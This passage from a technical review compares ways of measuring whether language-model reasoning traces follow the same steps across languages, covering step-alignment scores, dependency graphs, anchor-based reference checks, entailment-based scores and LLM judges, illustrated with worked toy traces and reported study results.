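Reasoning Path Divergence does not score order. Sun and colleagues compare traces across languages, scoring content and order separately and matching steps in both directions. They gave six models 500 questions from each of three benchmarks, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese. The benchmarks were MMLU-ProX (multiple-choice academic questions), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need general knowledge) and SciBench. This gave 18 combinations of model and benchmark, each with 21 language pairs.

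The method starts with single sentences. Raw cosine similarities are hard to compare across languages because the value for unrelated sentences varies. On StrategyQA with Claude Opus 4.6, it ranged from 0.157 to 0.381 depending on the language pair. Sun and colleagues therefore rescale each similarity between a floor and a ceiling:

$$\tilde c(u,v)=\text{clip}\left(\frac{\cos(u,v)-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}},\;0,\;1\right)$$

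The floor is the average similarity between sentences from traces on different questions. The ceiling is the 90th percentile of similarities between sentences and their own translations. "Clip" sets results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1. With this calibration, a raw cosine of 0.38 would count as "unrelated" in one language pair and almost a third of the way to the ceiling in another. For two English traces, the researchers used paraphrases to set the ceiling, because translating English into English would just repeat the sentence.

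Matching then happens at two levels. To compare step $i$ of one trace with step $j$ of another, a program finds the best match in $j$ for each sentence of $i$ and averages the results. It does the same from $j$ to $i$. The similarity of the two steps, $\sigma_{ij}$, is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either is low. The same procedure applied to whole steps gives the structural score $S$. For traces with $t_a$ and $t_b$ steps,

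$$S_{a\to b}=\frac{1}{t_a}\sum_i\max_j\sigma_{ij},\qquad S_{b\to a}=\frac{1}{t_b}\sum_j\max_i\sigma_{ij},\qquad S=\frac{2\,S_{a\to b}\,S_{b\to a}}{S_{a\to b}+S_{b\to a}}$$

Suppose a longer trace contains A's three steps plus three unrelated ones. Every step of A has a perfect match in the longer trace, so the score in that direction is 1. Only half of the longer trace's steps have a perfect match in A, so the score in the other direction is 0.5, and $S$ is 0.67. If the summaries preserved the same steps, Reasoning Path Divergence would be 0.

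The order score is a soft version of Kendall's tau. Because a step may resemble several others, each possible match gets a weight:

$$w_{ij}=\frac{\sigma_{ij}^3}{\sum_{j'}\sigma_{ij'}^3}$$

Cubing favours the clearest match. If a step has similarities of 0.9 and 0.3 to two candidates, the weights are 0.96 and 0.04, compared with 0.75 and 0.25 without cubing. For every pair of steps in the first trace, a program then adds up the weight on matches in the same order and subtracts the weight on matches in the opposite order:

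$$\tau_{a\to b}=\frac{2}{t_a(t_a-1)}\sum_{i<k}\Big(\sum_{j<l}w_{ij}w_{kl}-\sum_{j>l}w_{ij}w_{kl}\Big)$$

The final $\tau$ is the average of both directions. If every step has one perfect match and no partial ones, $\tau$ equals ordinary Kendall's tau, so A and B would get an $S$ of 1 and a $\tau$ of 1/3.

For comparison, Sun and colleagues also calculate a whole-answer score $H$, the cosine similarity between embeddings of the two complete traces. They compute these embeddings with BGE-M3 because LaBSE, which they use for $S$ and $\tau$, accepts only 256 tokens.

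### What the scores show, and how people rated the same pairs

$H$ and $S$ can differ widely. One model gave the same answer in English and Spanish when asked whether it is safe to wear sandals in snow, with an $H$ of 0.875 but an $S$ of 0.338. The English trace considers whether thick socks would help, while the Spanish trace compares sandals with winter boots.

Since $H$ and $S$ are on different scales, the researchers compare ranks. Within each combination of model, benchmark and language pair, they take the quarter of trace pairs with the highest $H$ and calculate the share that falls outside the top quarter for $S$. This share would be 0% if both scores ranked the pairs identically and about 75% if they were unrelated. Across the 18 combinations of model and benchmark, it ranged from 52.1% to 67.3%, so whole-answer similarity is only a weak guide to whether the steps match. On average,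 12.4% of the pairs with the highest $H$ were in the bottom quarter for $S$. A similar mismatch appeared when both traces were in English, so translation is not the main cause.

The mismatch does not show which score is better, so bilingual annotators rated 60 English–Chinese and 60 English–Spanish pairs of correct traces from Claude Opus 4.6. They labelled the reasoning in each pair as the same, partially different or substantially different, without seeing any scores. The researchers chose pairs with high, middle and low values of both $H$ and $S$ to test fairly how well each score predicted the ratings.

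The annotators' ratings had rank correlations of 0.37 (Chinese) and 0.44 (Spanish) with $S$, and 0.42 and 0.38 with $\tau$. Their correlations with $H$ were −0.07 and 0.03, no better than chance. The difference between the correlations for $S$ and $H$ was statistically significant in both studies (p = 0.007). A language model's ratings of the Chinese pairs also matched the annotators' ratings less closely than $S$ did.

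These correlations are moderate. The annotators did not always agree with each other, which limits how well any score could predict their ratings. Their agreement was 0.41 for Chinese and 0.58 for Spanish, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Both studies also used traces from only one model.

Under their instructions, the annotators counted a missing or merged step as a partial difference, even if the overall path was the same. In the English–Chinese pairs with the lowest $S$, they named missing content most often (48%) and wording least often (11%). So the ratings support $S$ as a measure of shared step content. They are weaker evidence on whether it can identify a different approach, which is what Lee and colleagues had people judge.

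Sun and colleagues advise against interpreting the absolute levels of $S$ and $\tau$. They recalculated $S$ with two other embedding models on three evaluations. The mismatch with $H$ stayed similar, at 50.1% to 65.5%, but the average gap between $H$ and $S$ changed from 0.207 to 0.225 with one model and 0.125 with the other, even though $H$ was the same. An $S$ of 0.6 can therefore only be read as high or low compared with other pairs scored by the same embedding model, not as a sign that two traces share 60% of their reasoning. The rankings by $S$ also changed somewhat, and the new ones had correlations of 0.70 to 0.91 with the originals.

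### Missing steps and steps of different sizes

Sun and colleagues also checked how the scores respond to deliberate changes. They took a short English trace on whether Aristotle could have used a laptop and compared it with altered versions of its Chinese translation.

| Change to the Chinese trace | $S$ | $\tau$ | $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct translation) | 0.827 | 0.960 | 0.851 |
| Steps in reverse order | 0.857 | −0.964 | 0.834 |
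| One step left out | 0.746 | 0.884 | 0.848 |
| Some steps merged | 0.723 | 0.891 | 0.826 |
| Steps split unevenly | 0.631 | 0.839 | 0.825 |
| Dates replaced by general claims | 0.366 | 0.643 | 0.779 |
| Trace on an unrelated topic | 0.035 | 0.495 | 0.346 |

Reversing the steps changes $\tau$ completely and leaves $S$ high, as intended. Leaving a step out lowers $S$ and barely changes $H$. Merging steps or splitting them unevenly removes no reasoning, but merging lowers $S$ slightly more than leaving a step out does, and uneven splitting lowers it much more. These results come from only one trace, but they suggest that a low $S$ can reflect how a model divides its text into steps.

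A real pair from SciBench shows the same pattern. The problem asks for the original pressure of a gas that has been compressed. The Hindi and Russian traces both find the initial volume, apply Boyle's law, convert the units and round to 3.38 atmospheres. Their $S$ was only 0.269, because the Russian trace lists the data in a separate step and the Hindi trace includes the data in its calculations. Their $\tau$ of 0.832 correctly shows that the steps come in a similar order.

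However, a high $\tau$ is not reliable by itself. The unrelated trace had a $\tau$ of 0.495, higher than the average for any of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. When no step has a good match, $\tau$ describes the order of bad matches, so it is useful only when $S$ is reasonably high.

### Changed numbers and negated steps

Traces A and D differ in one sum and its consequence, the difference that step measures are most likely to miss. Ju and colleagues' prompt would reduce both to something like "find the total, add the multiples, subtract", with a divergence near 0. That result is right for comparing approaches, but it does not help explain why one trace ends in 147 and the other in 126.

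$S$ keeps the figures, but embeddings represent numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each question had two answers that differed only in a number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. The correct answer's embedding was closer to the question's 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. The embedding model used for Reasoning Path Divergence reached 55.1% on two-digit whole numbers. The task also depends on how the embedding represents "over", so it doesn't directly measure how much changing one figure moves a sentence's embedding.

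Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested numbers more directly by comparing short phrases such as "2 meters" and "3 meters" in 24 embedding models. In their two example models, "2.5 meters" was more similar to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". Similarity depended strongly on shared characters. The embeddings correctly ranked which of two quantities was closer to a third 68% of the time on average, and 73% with LaBSE. A step containing 63 and one containing 84 could therefore have nearly identical embeddings, particularly if the rest of the sentence is the same.

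Even with a perfect embedding, averaging can hide a fatal mistake. Suppose two traces have fifteen steps each, and fourteen match perfectly while the last has no counterpart. $S$ is then 14/15, or 0.93. The average $S$ for pairs of correct traces was between 0.50 and 0.63, so a trace with a fatal mistake can score closer to the correct original than another correct trace does. Checking the score of each step helps, but it also produces false alarms. In Sun and colleagues' data, the last step matched less well than the middle steps, even though both traces stated the same correct answer in that step.

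The researchers describe a real case that resembles A and D. Claude Opus 4.6 had to compare the yearly premiums of two kinds of life insurance for $15,000. In English, Spanish and Chinese, it followed the same procedure of taking a rate per $1,000 for each policy, multiplying by 15 and choosing the nearest option. But it assumed different rates in each language and chose three different options, all wrong.

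Comparing the numbers is a more promising way to catch such differences. *FinChain* (2025) does this for financial problems with ChainEval, a method that compares each step's meaning and computed value with those in a reference solution. For A and D, that would reveal that A computes 63 where D computes 84. ChainEval aligns steps by dynamic time warping, which lets several steps match a single one but does not let matches cross, so the swapped steps in B would still cause mismatches. Comparing the results without regard to order would avoid this. A and B both produce 210, 63 and 147, while D produces 210, 84 and 126. C shares only the 147 with A, so different numbers can come from either a mistake or another method, and someone has to read the steps to tell which.

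Negation is a similar problem, because "the second case is possible" and "the second case is not possible" share almost all their words but take a solution in opposite directions. None of Sun and colleagues' deliberate changes negates a step, so the effect on $S$ is unknown. Users of the score can check it by negating one step in a copy of a trace and comparing the drop in $S$ with the drop from a paraphrase. Minus signs may be less of a problem, since Opitz and Michail found that their two example models roughly separated negative quantities from positive ones.

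Another option is a model trained to recognise entailment, which holds when one statement must be true if another is. Such models usually also label pairs that contradict each other. A program could use embeddings to find matching steps, then an entailment model to check whether each matched pair agrees.

### Loops and abandoned attempts

Sun and colleagues told the models to write numbered steps, and most traces were short, with no more than 15 steps. Long traces from reasoning models also contain repetition and failed attempts, which affect each score differently.

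Suppose a trace repeats step M five times in a row, and A has it once. Each copy matches A's step perfectly, so $S$ stays at 1. Edit distance rises to 4, and $\tau$ falls to 0.76 because two copies that match the same step count as neither in order nor out of order. $S$ is the most useful measure for someone who wants to ignore rechecking, but it would also hide that a model is stuck in a loop.

Abandoned attempts are harder to handle. One trace might abandon pairing and finish by subtraction, while another abandons subtraction and finishes by pairing. The two contain nearly the same steps, so $S$ would be high even though their answers come from different methods. The different order would lower $\tau$, but so would swapping two independent steps. None of these scores reflects which steps the final answer uses.

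The result of Reasoning Path Divergence depends on the summariser. Ju and colleagues' prompt has no rule for failed attempts, so the summariser may include one as a step or leave it out. It also has to compress long traces heavily. If it summarised an average trace from Chen and colleagues' AIME collection in five steps, each step would have to cover nearly 40 paragraphs.

Length also makes accidental matches more likely. Each step is scored by its best match, and a longer trace has more candidates, so $S$ can rise even when the traces share no more reasoning. Liu and Shu's check with random texts of similar length would work here too, with traces on other problems as the random texts.

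## Comparing which steps depend on which

Step alignment shows which steps two traces share, but not how each trace uses them. The arrows of a dependency graph add this information.

### From text to graph

Building a graph involves splitting the trace into claims, merging claims that repeat each other, and drawing the arrows. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* describes CoT2Graph, a system that does this for long traces. A parser splits the text into steps, then a small language model (Llama 3.1 8B) labels how the later step in every pair relates to the earlier one. The later step may follow from the earlier one, use it as background, comment on it, plan or check the reasoning, repeat the earlier step, or be unrelated to it.

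CoT2Graph merges repeated steps into one point that keeps the arrows of every copy. In its data, 10.8% of steps belonged to a group of repeats. Merging solves the problem of traces that loop, since a trace that repeats a step five times gets the same graph as one that states it once. But merging can also make the graph circular. If a trace states a result, derives a second result from it and then rederives the first from the second, the merged graph has arrows in both directions between the two results.

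Checking every pair of steps in a 191-step trace, the average length in Chen and colleagues' AIME collection, takes 18,145 comparisons. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead ask a model, once per step, which earlier steps that step continues from. The model chooses from the current line of reasoning and a few endpoints of other branches. This takes only 190 questions, but a step that returns to the middle of an old branch may not get the right arrow.

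They then collapse each unbranched run of steps into a single point, so it no longer matters whether the parser cut a stretch of algebra into two steps or ten. They aim to judge which of two correct traces is better, which is a different question from ours because two equally good traces can solve a problem in different ways.

An entailment classifier, a model trained to recognise when one statement follows from another, can also draw the arrows. But it would fail on trace A if it were given only one earlier step at a time. The answer of 147 follows from the total of 210 and the sum of 63 together, not from either alone, so the classifier needs both as a single premise.

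Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, include this in their definition of a dependency. For a problem $q$, the support of step $a_i$ is a smallest sufficient set of earlier steps:

$$\sigma(a_i)\in\min_{\subseteq}\big\{S\subseteq\{a_1,\dots,a_{i-1}\}:\; q;\,S\vdash a_i\big\}$$

The symbol $\vdash$ means that the step is "locally derivable" from the problem and the set $S$. "Smallest" means that removing any member would make the set insufficient. The word "locally" matters because a capable reader could get 147 from the problem alone by adding fourteen numbers, and the subtraction would then need no arrows.

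A step can also have more than one smallest set of supporting steps. Suppose a trace reaches 147 by subtraction and confirms it by pairing. Either route is enough, but if a program merges the two statements of 147, the graph will look as if the answer needs both. A mistake in the 63 used in the subtraction would then seem to invalidate the answer, even though the pairing still supports it. For consistency checks, the graph should therefore record which arrows belong to the same route.

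All these arrows show what the text presents as support for a step, but the model may rely on something else. Liu and colleagues measure this difference by comparing how well the model predicts a step from its support alone and from all the preceding text. If the step is much more likely given all the preceding text, the model is using information that the graph leaves out.

### The graphs of the four traces

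As before, T is the total of 210, M is the sum of the multiples and R is the final subtraction. Traces A and B have the same graph, with arrows from T and M to R. Trace C's graph is a chain from the list of pairs (P) to the list of their sums (Q) to the answer. Trace D has the same arrows as A, but its M contains 84 and its R contains 126.

The graph also solves the problem of abandoned attempts, as in the two traces that try both pairing and subtraction but finish with different methods. A program can follow the arrows backwards from each answer and drop every step it doesn't reach. This leaves T, M and R in the trace that finishes by subtraction, and P, Q and R in the one that finishes by pairing.

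Graph edit distance is the smallest number of changes that turns one graph into another, where a change inserts, deletes or replaces a point or an arrow. Turning A into C takes four changes: T becomes Q, M becomes P, the arrow from M to R disappears, and a new arrow joins P to Q. In the table, C's last step again counts as a match for R.

| Pair | Edit distance over steps | Graph edit distance | Graph edit distance, ignoring content |
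|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| A and D | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Unlike edit distance over steps, graph edit distance separates all three pairs, but only if it compares what the points contain, because the graphs of a correct trace and a wrong one have the same shape.

### A distance that combines structure and conclusion

Exact graph edit distance is slow to compute on real traces, and their claims rarely match word for word. In *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?*, Revalor, Rehman and Pal (2026) propose an approximate version. They ask a model to answer in three to six one-sentence steps and to list, after each step, the earlier steps it requires. GPT-4o splits the steps into single facts, which keep the declared dependencies, and an embedding model turns each fact into a vector.

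A program then pairs up the facts of two graphs at the lowest total cost. Each pair costs 1 minus its cosine similarity, and each leftover fact costs 1. The program matches the arrows separately in the same way. Dividing the total cost by the average number of facts in the two graphs gives the normalised distance $g$. The similarity of the two traces is

$$\text{similarity}=0.4\,c+0.6\,e^{-5g^2}$$

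and their distance is 1 minus that. Here $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two conclusions. The exponential tolerates small differences, which may only reflect how GPT-4o split the facts, and penalises large ones heavily. For identical conclusions ($c=1$), the formula gives:

| Normalised distance $g$ | Similarity | Final distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
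| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

At $g=0.6$, for example, the exponential is $e^{-1.8}=0.165$, so the similarity is $0.4+0.6\times0.165$, or about 0.50. Two traces with identical conclusions get at least 0.4 from the first term, so their distance can't exceed 0.6, even if they share nothing else.

The formula would barely separate A from D. Suppose each changed step and each changed arrow has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with its original, which is plausible because embeddings represent numbers poorly. Two steps and two arrows change, so the cost is 0.20 and $g$ is 0.067. With a conclusion similarity of 0.95, the final distance is 0.03. That is reasonable for comparing approaches, but it doesn't show that one answer is wrong.

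Setting $c$ to 0 whenever the answers differ would raise the distance between A and D to 0.41. But traces that reach the same answer differently can also be 0.41 apart, so the distance alone wouldn't show whether the answers match. Reporting the answer match and the structural similarity separately avoids this problem.

The formula treats every fact without an outgoing arrow as part of the conclusion and averages the embeddings of these facts. Abandoned attempts usually end in such facts, so the "conclusion" of a long trace could be mostly dead ends. The measure also matches facts and arrows separately, which makes it less sensitive to shape than its name suggests. A and C both have three facts and two arrows, so every fact and arrow has a match, and the difference between a fork and a chain can show up only in the embeddings.

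Revalor and colleagues repeated the analysis with 10 to 20 steps per trace. The raw edit cost rose by a factor of 1.7 to 3.4, while the final distance changed by at most 0.07 in seven of nine comparisons. In the other two, for DeepSeek-R1 on two of the three datasets, the distance fell from 0.34 to 0.23, although they describe it as stable in all nine. These longer traces still followed the required format, so the result is weak evidence about the free-form traces that reasoning models write.

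There is also no direct evidence that the distance matches people's judgments of whether two traces reason alike. The researchers tested it on other tasks, such as selecting answers, where it lowered the accuracy of the smallest of their three models and made no significant difference for the largest.

### Checking a trace against reference graphs

Two graphs are easier to compare when they use the same list of points. *Beyond Input Understanding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gets a shared list of points from reference solutions. For each mathematics problem, one language model writes five solutions in English and another turns each into a graph. The points, called anchors, are equations or facts that can be checked in any language, such as "16 − 3 − 4 = 9".

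The second model then reads a new trace and gives each anchor one of four labels. An anchor is committed if the trace establishes it correctly and attempted if the trace only gets part of the way. It is wrong if the trace derives something incompatible, and missing if the trace has nothing relevant. Three scores summarise the result:

- Committed anchor recall is the share of anchors that the trace commits.
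- Path monotonic fidelity is the share of the reference graph's arrows for which the trace commits both ends, with the earlier result appearing no later than the one that uses it.
- Harmful action rate is the share of relevant mathematical actions that do damage, such as wrong arithmetic or an unproductive loop.

The program calculates the scores against all five graphs and keeps the best match. If trace A were the only reference and R simply stood for the correct answer, the other traces would score as follows.

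| Trace | T | M | R | Anchor recall | Path fidelity | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | committed | committed | committed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | missing | missing | committed | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| D | committed | wrong | wrong | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

Trace C is correct and trace D is not, but they have the same recall and path fidelity. The labels distinguish them, because a different method leaves anchors missing, while a mistake makes them wrong. The list of labels is therefore more useful than the scores for comparing two traces. It also shows that D first goes wrong at M.

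If one of the references used pairing, C would match it perfectly. Five references help only if they cover the methods that models use, and all five come from the same model. Zhang and colleagues compared each reference trace with the graphs of the other four, and recall for the best match averaged 0.98. So a reference rarely used a method that none of the others used, although the figure could be the same if the references were split between two methods, with more than one using each.

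Path fidelity is also limited because it checks the order in which results appear, not whether the trace uses them. A trace that states 210 and 63 but finds 147 by adding the fourteen numbers directly would still get a path fidelity of 1.

Zhang and colleagues used the method to study how the language of a trace affects reasoning. They kept the problems in English and had three Qwen3 models reason in each of 12 languages. The table shows some of the results for the 4-billion-parameter model on 125 problems of medium difficulty.

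| Language of the trace | Correct answers | Anchor recall | Path fidelity | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Chinese | 49.6% | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| French | 43.2% | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Thai | 35.2% | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| Bengali | 16.0% | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Telugu | 4.0% | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| Swahili | 0.0% | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.69 |

The model solved about half of the English problems when it reasoned in English. When it reasoned in Swahili on the same problems, it missed most of the intermediate results and often made errors or got stuck in loops. Swahili recall rose only to 0.28 with the largest model.

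Correct traces were much more alike across languages. On the same problems, correct French traces committed 89% of the anchors and correct English ones 91%. This suggests the model mostly used similar methods in both languages but failed more often in French. The gap was larger for Bengali, where correct traces committed 79%.

Averaged over all models, difficulty levels and non-English languages, recall was 0.91 for correct traces and 0.36 for incorrect ones. Part of this gap arises because a trace with a wrong answer cannot commit the final anchor. On the hardest problems, correct traces missed 21% of the anchors. They may have skipped steps or used a method outside the references, but the scores don't distinguish between the two.

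Two people audited 240 cases in French, Swahili, Bengali and Telugu. They accepted 97.5% of the anchors and 96.5% of the arrows, and the automatic scores for recall and path fidelity differed from theirs by about 0.05 on average. The method was less accurate in French, where path fidelity was off by 0.118 and only 65.4% of the flagged harmful actions were real. Path fidelity was off by 0.014 in Swahili, but most Swahili scores are close to 0, so the automatic and human scores have little room to differ. The French figures are therefore a better guide to the method's accuracy on two competent traces.

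### Comparing patterns of entailment

The Alignment Score avoids drawing arrows altogether. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens*, apply an entailment classifier to every pair of steps within a trace. For each pair, the classifier gives three probabilities, for entailment, contradiction and neither. The entropy of these probabilities measures how undecided the classifier is:

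$$H=-\sum_{k} p_k\log_2 p_k$$

It is 0 when the classifier is certain and 1.58 when all three options are equally likely. The entropies for all pairs form a matrix. A program scales the values above the diagonal so that they add up to 1 and does the same for a reference trace. If $p$ and $r$ are the two lists that result, and $m$ is their average, the score is

$$\text{Alignment Score}=100\left(1-\frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{m_i}-\frac{1}{2}\sum_i r_i\log\frac{r_i}{m_i}\right)$$

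The score subtracts the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical lists. *Chasing Consistency* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of this work, used the related Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit.

Entropy depends only on how certain the classifier is, so a definite entailment and a definite contradiction give the same value, and negating a step could leave the score unchanged. The score also never compares a step with its counterpart in the other trace. Two traces about different subjects get 100 if the classifier is equally uncertain about both at each position.

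Order is a problem here too. Suppose the scaled entropies for trace A are 0.1 for T with M, 0.3 for T with R and 0.6 for M with R. Trace B puts M first, so the same values come in the order 0.1, 0.6, 0.3. With base-2 logarithms, B scores about 93 against A, even though the two have the same dependency graph.

That loss of 7 points is large compared with the differences Wang and colleagues report between models. They tested eight models on 1,024 multiple-choice science questions, using reference traces with one to four reasoning steps, or "hops". Average scores ranged from 76.0 for Falcon-7B to 84.0 for DeepSeek-R1. Each model's scores had a standard deviation of about 16 or 17 points, so you can't tell much about a particular trace from a single score.

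The models' average scores correlated at 0.83 to 0.88 with their results on three standard benchmarks. Stronger models therefore produced patterns closer to the references, but eight averages cannot show that the score works for individual pairs of traces. The prompts also included a reference trace as an example, so the score partly measures how well a model imitates it.

Most models scored highest on two-hop traces, but the one-hop results are hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues explain that a one-hop trace has only one entropy value. A single value always becomes 1 when scaled to add up to 1, so the published formula should give every one-hop trace a score of 100. The reported averages are between 75 and 82, so the actual calculation must have differed from the formula.

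The researchers also sampled several traces per question and kept the one with the highest score. Accuracy was 0.57 percentage points higher on average than with a majority vote. A second method took the majority answer first and then picked the highest-scoring trace that supported it. Its answer can differ from the majority vote only when there is a tie, but its accuracy was still 0.38 points higher. The gain from the first method is therefore probably mostly noise.

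A language model that compared the explanations rated the traces picked by the second method more coherent in 28.5% of comparisons and less coherent in 12.0%, with the rest tied. The score may therefore help pick a clear explanation, but it is a poor way to tell whether two traces depend on the same steps.

### Errors in the extracted graphs

Any comparison of graphs depends on having the right arrows, which show which steps depend on which. This should be easy in Revalor and colleagues' set-up, because the model states the dependencies itself and a second model only has to copy them. The team compared a language model's verdicts with a person's on 50 graphs, then had it check 1,500 graphs from each of four extraction models. At least 95% of the graphs contained no invented facts, but only 69% to 77% had valid dependencies. The extraction models sometimes left out arrows when the answers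 were complex.

With GPT-4o, 74.1% of the graphs had valid dependencies. If errors in different graphs are independent, both graphs in a pair are valid only about 55% of the time. A small difference between two graphs may therefore come from an extraction error.

Both graphs in a comparison also have to come from the same extraction model, because models differ in how many facts they extract. For graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o extracted 24.3 facts per trace on average and GPT-OSS-120B extracted 15.3. If they produced graphs of 24 and 15 facts from the same trace, nine facts would be left unmatched, so $g$ would be at least 0.46 and the final distance at least 0.39, even if everything else matched perfectly. The average distances between different traces on these questions were only 0.09 to 0.34.

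Free-form traces are harder because the dependencies aren't explicit in the text. CoT2Graph agreed with human labels on 85.3% of 95 arrows, with a kappa of 0.82 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). This is good agreement, but with so few arrows the true figure could plausibly be from 78% to 92%. If each arrow is right 85.3% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of five arrows is entirely right only 45% of the time. The claim that an answer depends on a particular early step is therefore much less certain than any single arrow.

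Even if every arrow is correct, the arrows don't show every difference between two traces. In CoT2Graph, a classifier given only a trace's structure, not its text, correctly identified 66.5% of redundant steps but just 7.9% of steps with errors such as a wrong calculation or an unsupported claim. Trace D has this kind of error, so finding it requires comparing the contents of the matched steps as well as the arrows.

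To see how much of a measured difference comes from extraction, someone comparing two traces can extract each trace's graph several times and calculate the distances between graphs of the same trace. If graphs of different traces are no further apart than graphs of the same trace, they provide no evidence that the reasoning differs.

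## Asking a language model whether the approach is the same

A more direct way to compare two traces is to show both to a language model and ask whether they solve the problem in the same way. Researchers call a model used like this an LLM judge. It can recognise the same method written in two notations, which the measures described so far often miss. But its answer depends on how the prompt defines "the same way".

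### What counts as a different approach

Lee and colleagues define two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools, set-up or viewpoint. Trace C uses much the same tools as A and B, but its different set-up makes it a separate approach. The definition doesn't cover trace D, because its answer is wrong.

A geometry problem from Lee and colleagues' data is harder to classify. A triangle has sides AB = 9, BC = 12 and AC = 15. The line that bisects the angle at C meets AB at D, and the task is to find the length of CD, which is $4\sqrt{10}$. All six of the model's solutions first use a theorem about angle bisectors to find AD = 5 and DB = 4. They then continue in three ways:

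- Four use a ready-made formula for the length of a bisector: $CD^2 = 15 \cdot 12\,(1 - 9^2/27^2) = 160$.
- One uses Stewart's theorem, which relates CD to the sides and to the two parts of AB: $9\,(CD^2 + 5 \cdot 4) = 15^2 \cdot 4 + 12^2 \cdot 5$.
- One uses the law of cosines in triangle ACD: $CD^2 = 15^2 + 5^2 - 2 \cdot 15 \cdot 5 \cdot \tfrac{3}{5} = 160$.

A strict reader would count three approaches, because the solutions rely on three different theorems and differ in which earlier results they use. The ready-made formula needs only the three sides, so the four solutions that use it never use the 5 and the 4 they worked out, while the other two need at least one of those numbers. A lenient reader would count one, because every solution finds D and then applies a standard result about lengths. The theorems are also closely related, since Stewart's theorem follows from the law of cosines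 and the ready-made formula follows from Stewart's theorem.

The definition allows both readings, so the judge's answer depends on the rest of the prompt. Lee and colleagues tell their judge to merge solutions when in doubt, and usually to merge two if the same one-sentence explanation of why they work fits both. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt with a finer definition, which also counts two solutions as different if they share a general approach but differ meaningfully in intermediate steps crucial to the solution. A judge given that prompt would be more likely to split the triangle solutions. A count of approaches therefore means little without the prompt used to produce it.

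### Ways of putting the question

The simplest method is to ask a model for a yes-or-no verdict on a pair of responses. Rahman and colleagues give GPT-4o the problem and two responses, let it reason briefly, and ask whether the strategies differ. Large sets would require too many comparisons, because 64 solutions form 2,016 pairs, so they compare each new solution with only one representative of each existing group.

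That shortcut assumes that if X matches Y and Y matches Z, then X matches Z. Suppose a judge matches Stewart's theorem with both the ready-made formula and the law of cosines, but doesn't match those two with each other. If the Stewart solution comes first, it represents the group, and all the other solutions join. If a ready-made formula solution comes first, the law of cosines solution starts a second group. The number of approaches therefore depends on the order of the solutions, even when the judge's verdicts are the same.

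Lee and colleagues use GPT-5.2 as a judge to sort up to eight solutions at a time into groups and give each group a name and a short explanation. The judge then sorts one representative from each group in a final round. This takes nine requests for 64 solutions, and readers can use the explanations to check the groups. But the final round can only merge groups, so it can't separate two solutions that the judge wrongly put together at first.

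A graded rubric allows for partial differences, such as a missing step. Sun and colleagues gave their annotators a three-grade rubric whose top grade, "substantially different", is for a different strategy, different premises or a different logical order of the core steps. A separate question is whether the difference would change what a reviewer concludes from the trace.

The judge can also list what happens in each trace before anyone compares the lists. *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called LOT, which looks for differences between two models. Llama 3.3 70B reads traces from both models on the same question and names behaviours that distinguish them, such as checking whether a method applies. It then labels other traces, either marking whether each behaviour occurs or labelling every sentence and counting. A simple statistical classifier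 uses the results to predict which model wrote a trace. When a prediction is wrong, Llama compares the two traces again and adds new behaviours to the list.

Each design needs instructions about which differences to ignore, and the published prompts vary widely.

| Design | What the judge should ignore | Rule for unclear cases |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on a pair (Rahman and colleagues) | no list, only reasons to call solutions different | differences in crucial intermediate steps count |
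| Grouping (Lee and colleagues) | notation, variable names, step order, level of detail, tidying of algebra, checks, equivalent reformulations | merge |
| Graded rubric (Sun and colleagues) | wording, translation, which trace is better | choose the more different grade |
| Behaviour lists (Chen and colleagues) | new behaviours that resemble ones already listed | none |

Lee and colleagues added their long list after early trials in which the judge labeled solutions as different because of notation, formatting and checks. Ju and colleagues' judge also tended to find too many differences, labeling 26% of same-strategy pairs as different. Chen and colleagues also replace the models' names with neutral ones, such as "Omelet", so that the judge can't use prior information about a model.

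Telling the model to ignore something can also hide useful information. Lee and colleagues' prompt tells the model to treat checks as irrelevant, so a trace that subtracts and then confirms its answer by pairing would join A's group, and the grouping would not show the extra support from the pairing.

### Two tests against human labels

Lee and colleagues tested their judge on the 80 pairs of solutions that people had labelled. It agreed with the final labels on 85% of the pairs, while the two people who labelled each pair agreed with each other on 80%. On the 64 pairs where the two people agreed, the judge disagreed with them on only 2. The researchers had written the prompt using other problems, so they did not tune it to these pairs.

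On the other 16 pairs, the two people disagreed and the researchers chose the final label. GPT-5.2's 85% agreement rate means 12 disagreements in total. Only 2 were on the clear pairs, so the other 10 must be among these 16, which is no better than guessing. Its verdicts are therefore much more reliable when people find the case clear. Claude Sonnet 5 also agreed with 85% of the labels, but it disagreed on 7 of the clear pairs and 5 of the unclear ones, so the two judges made quite different mistakes despite having the same overall score.

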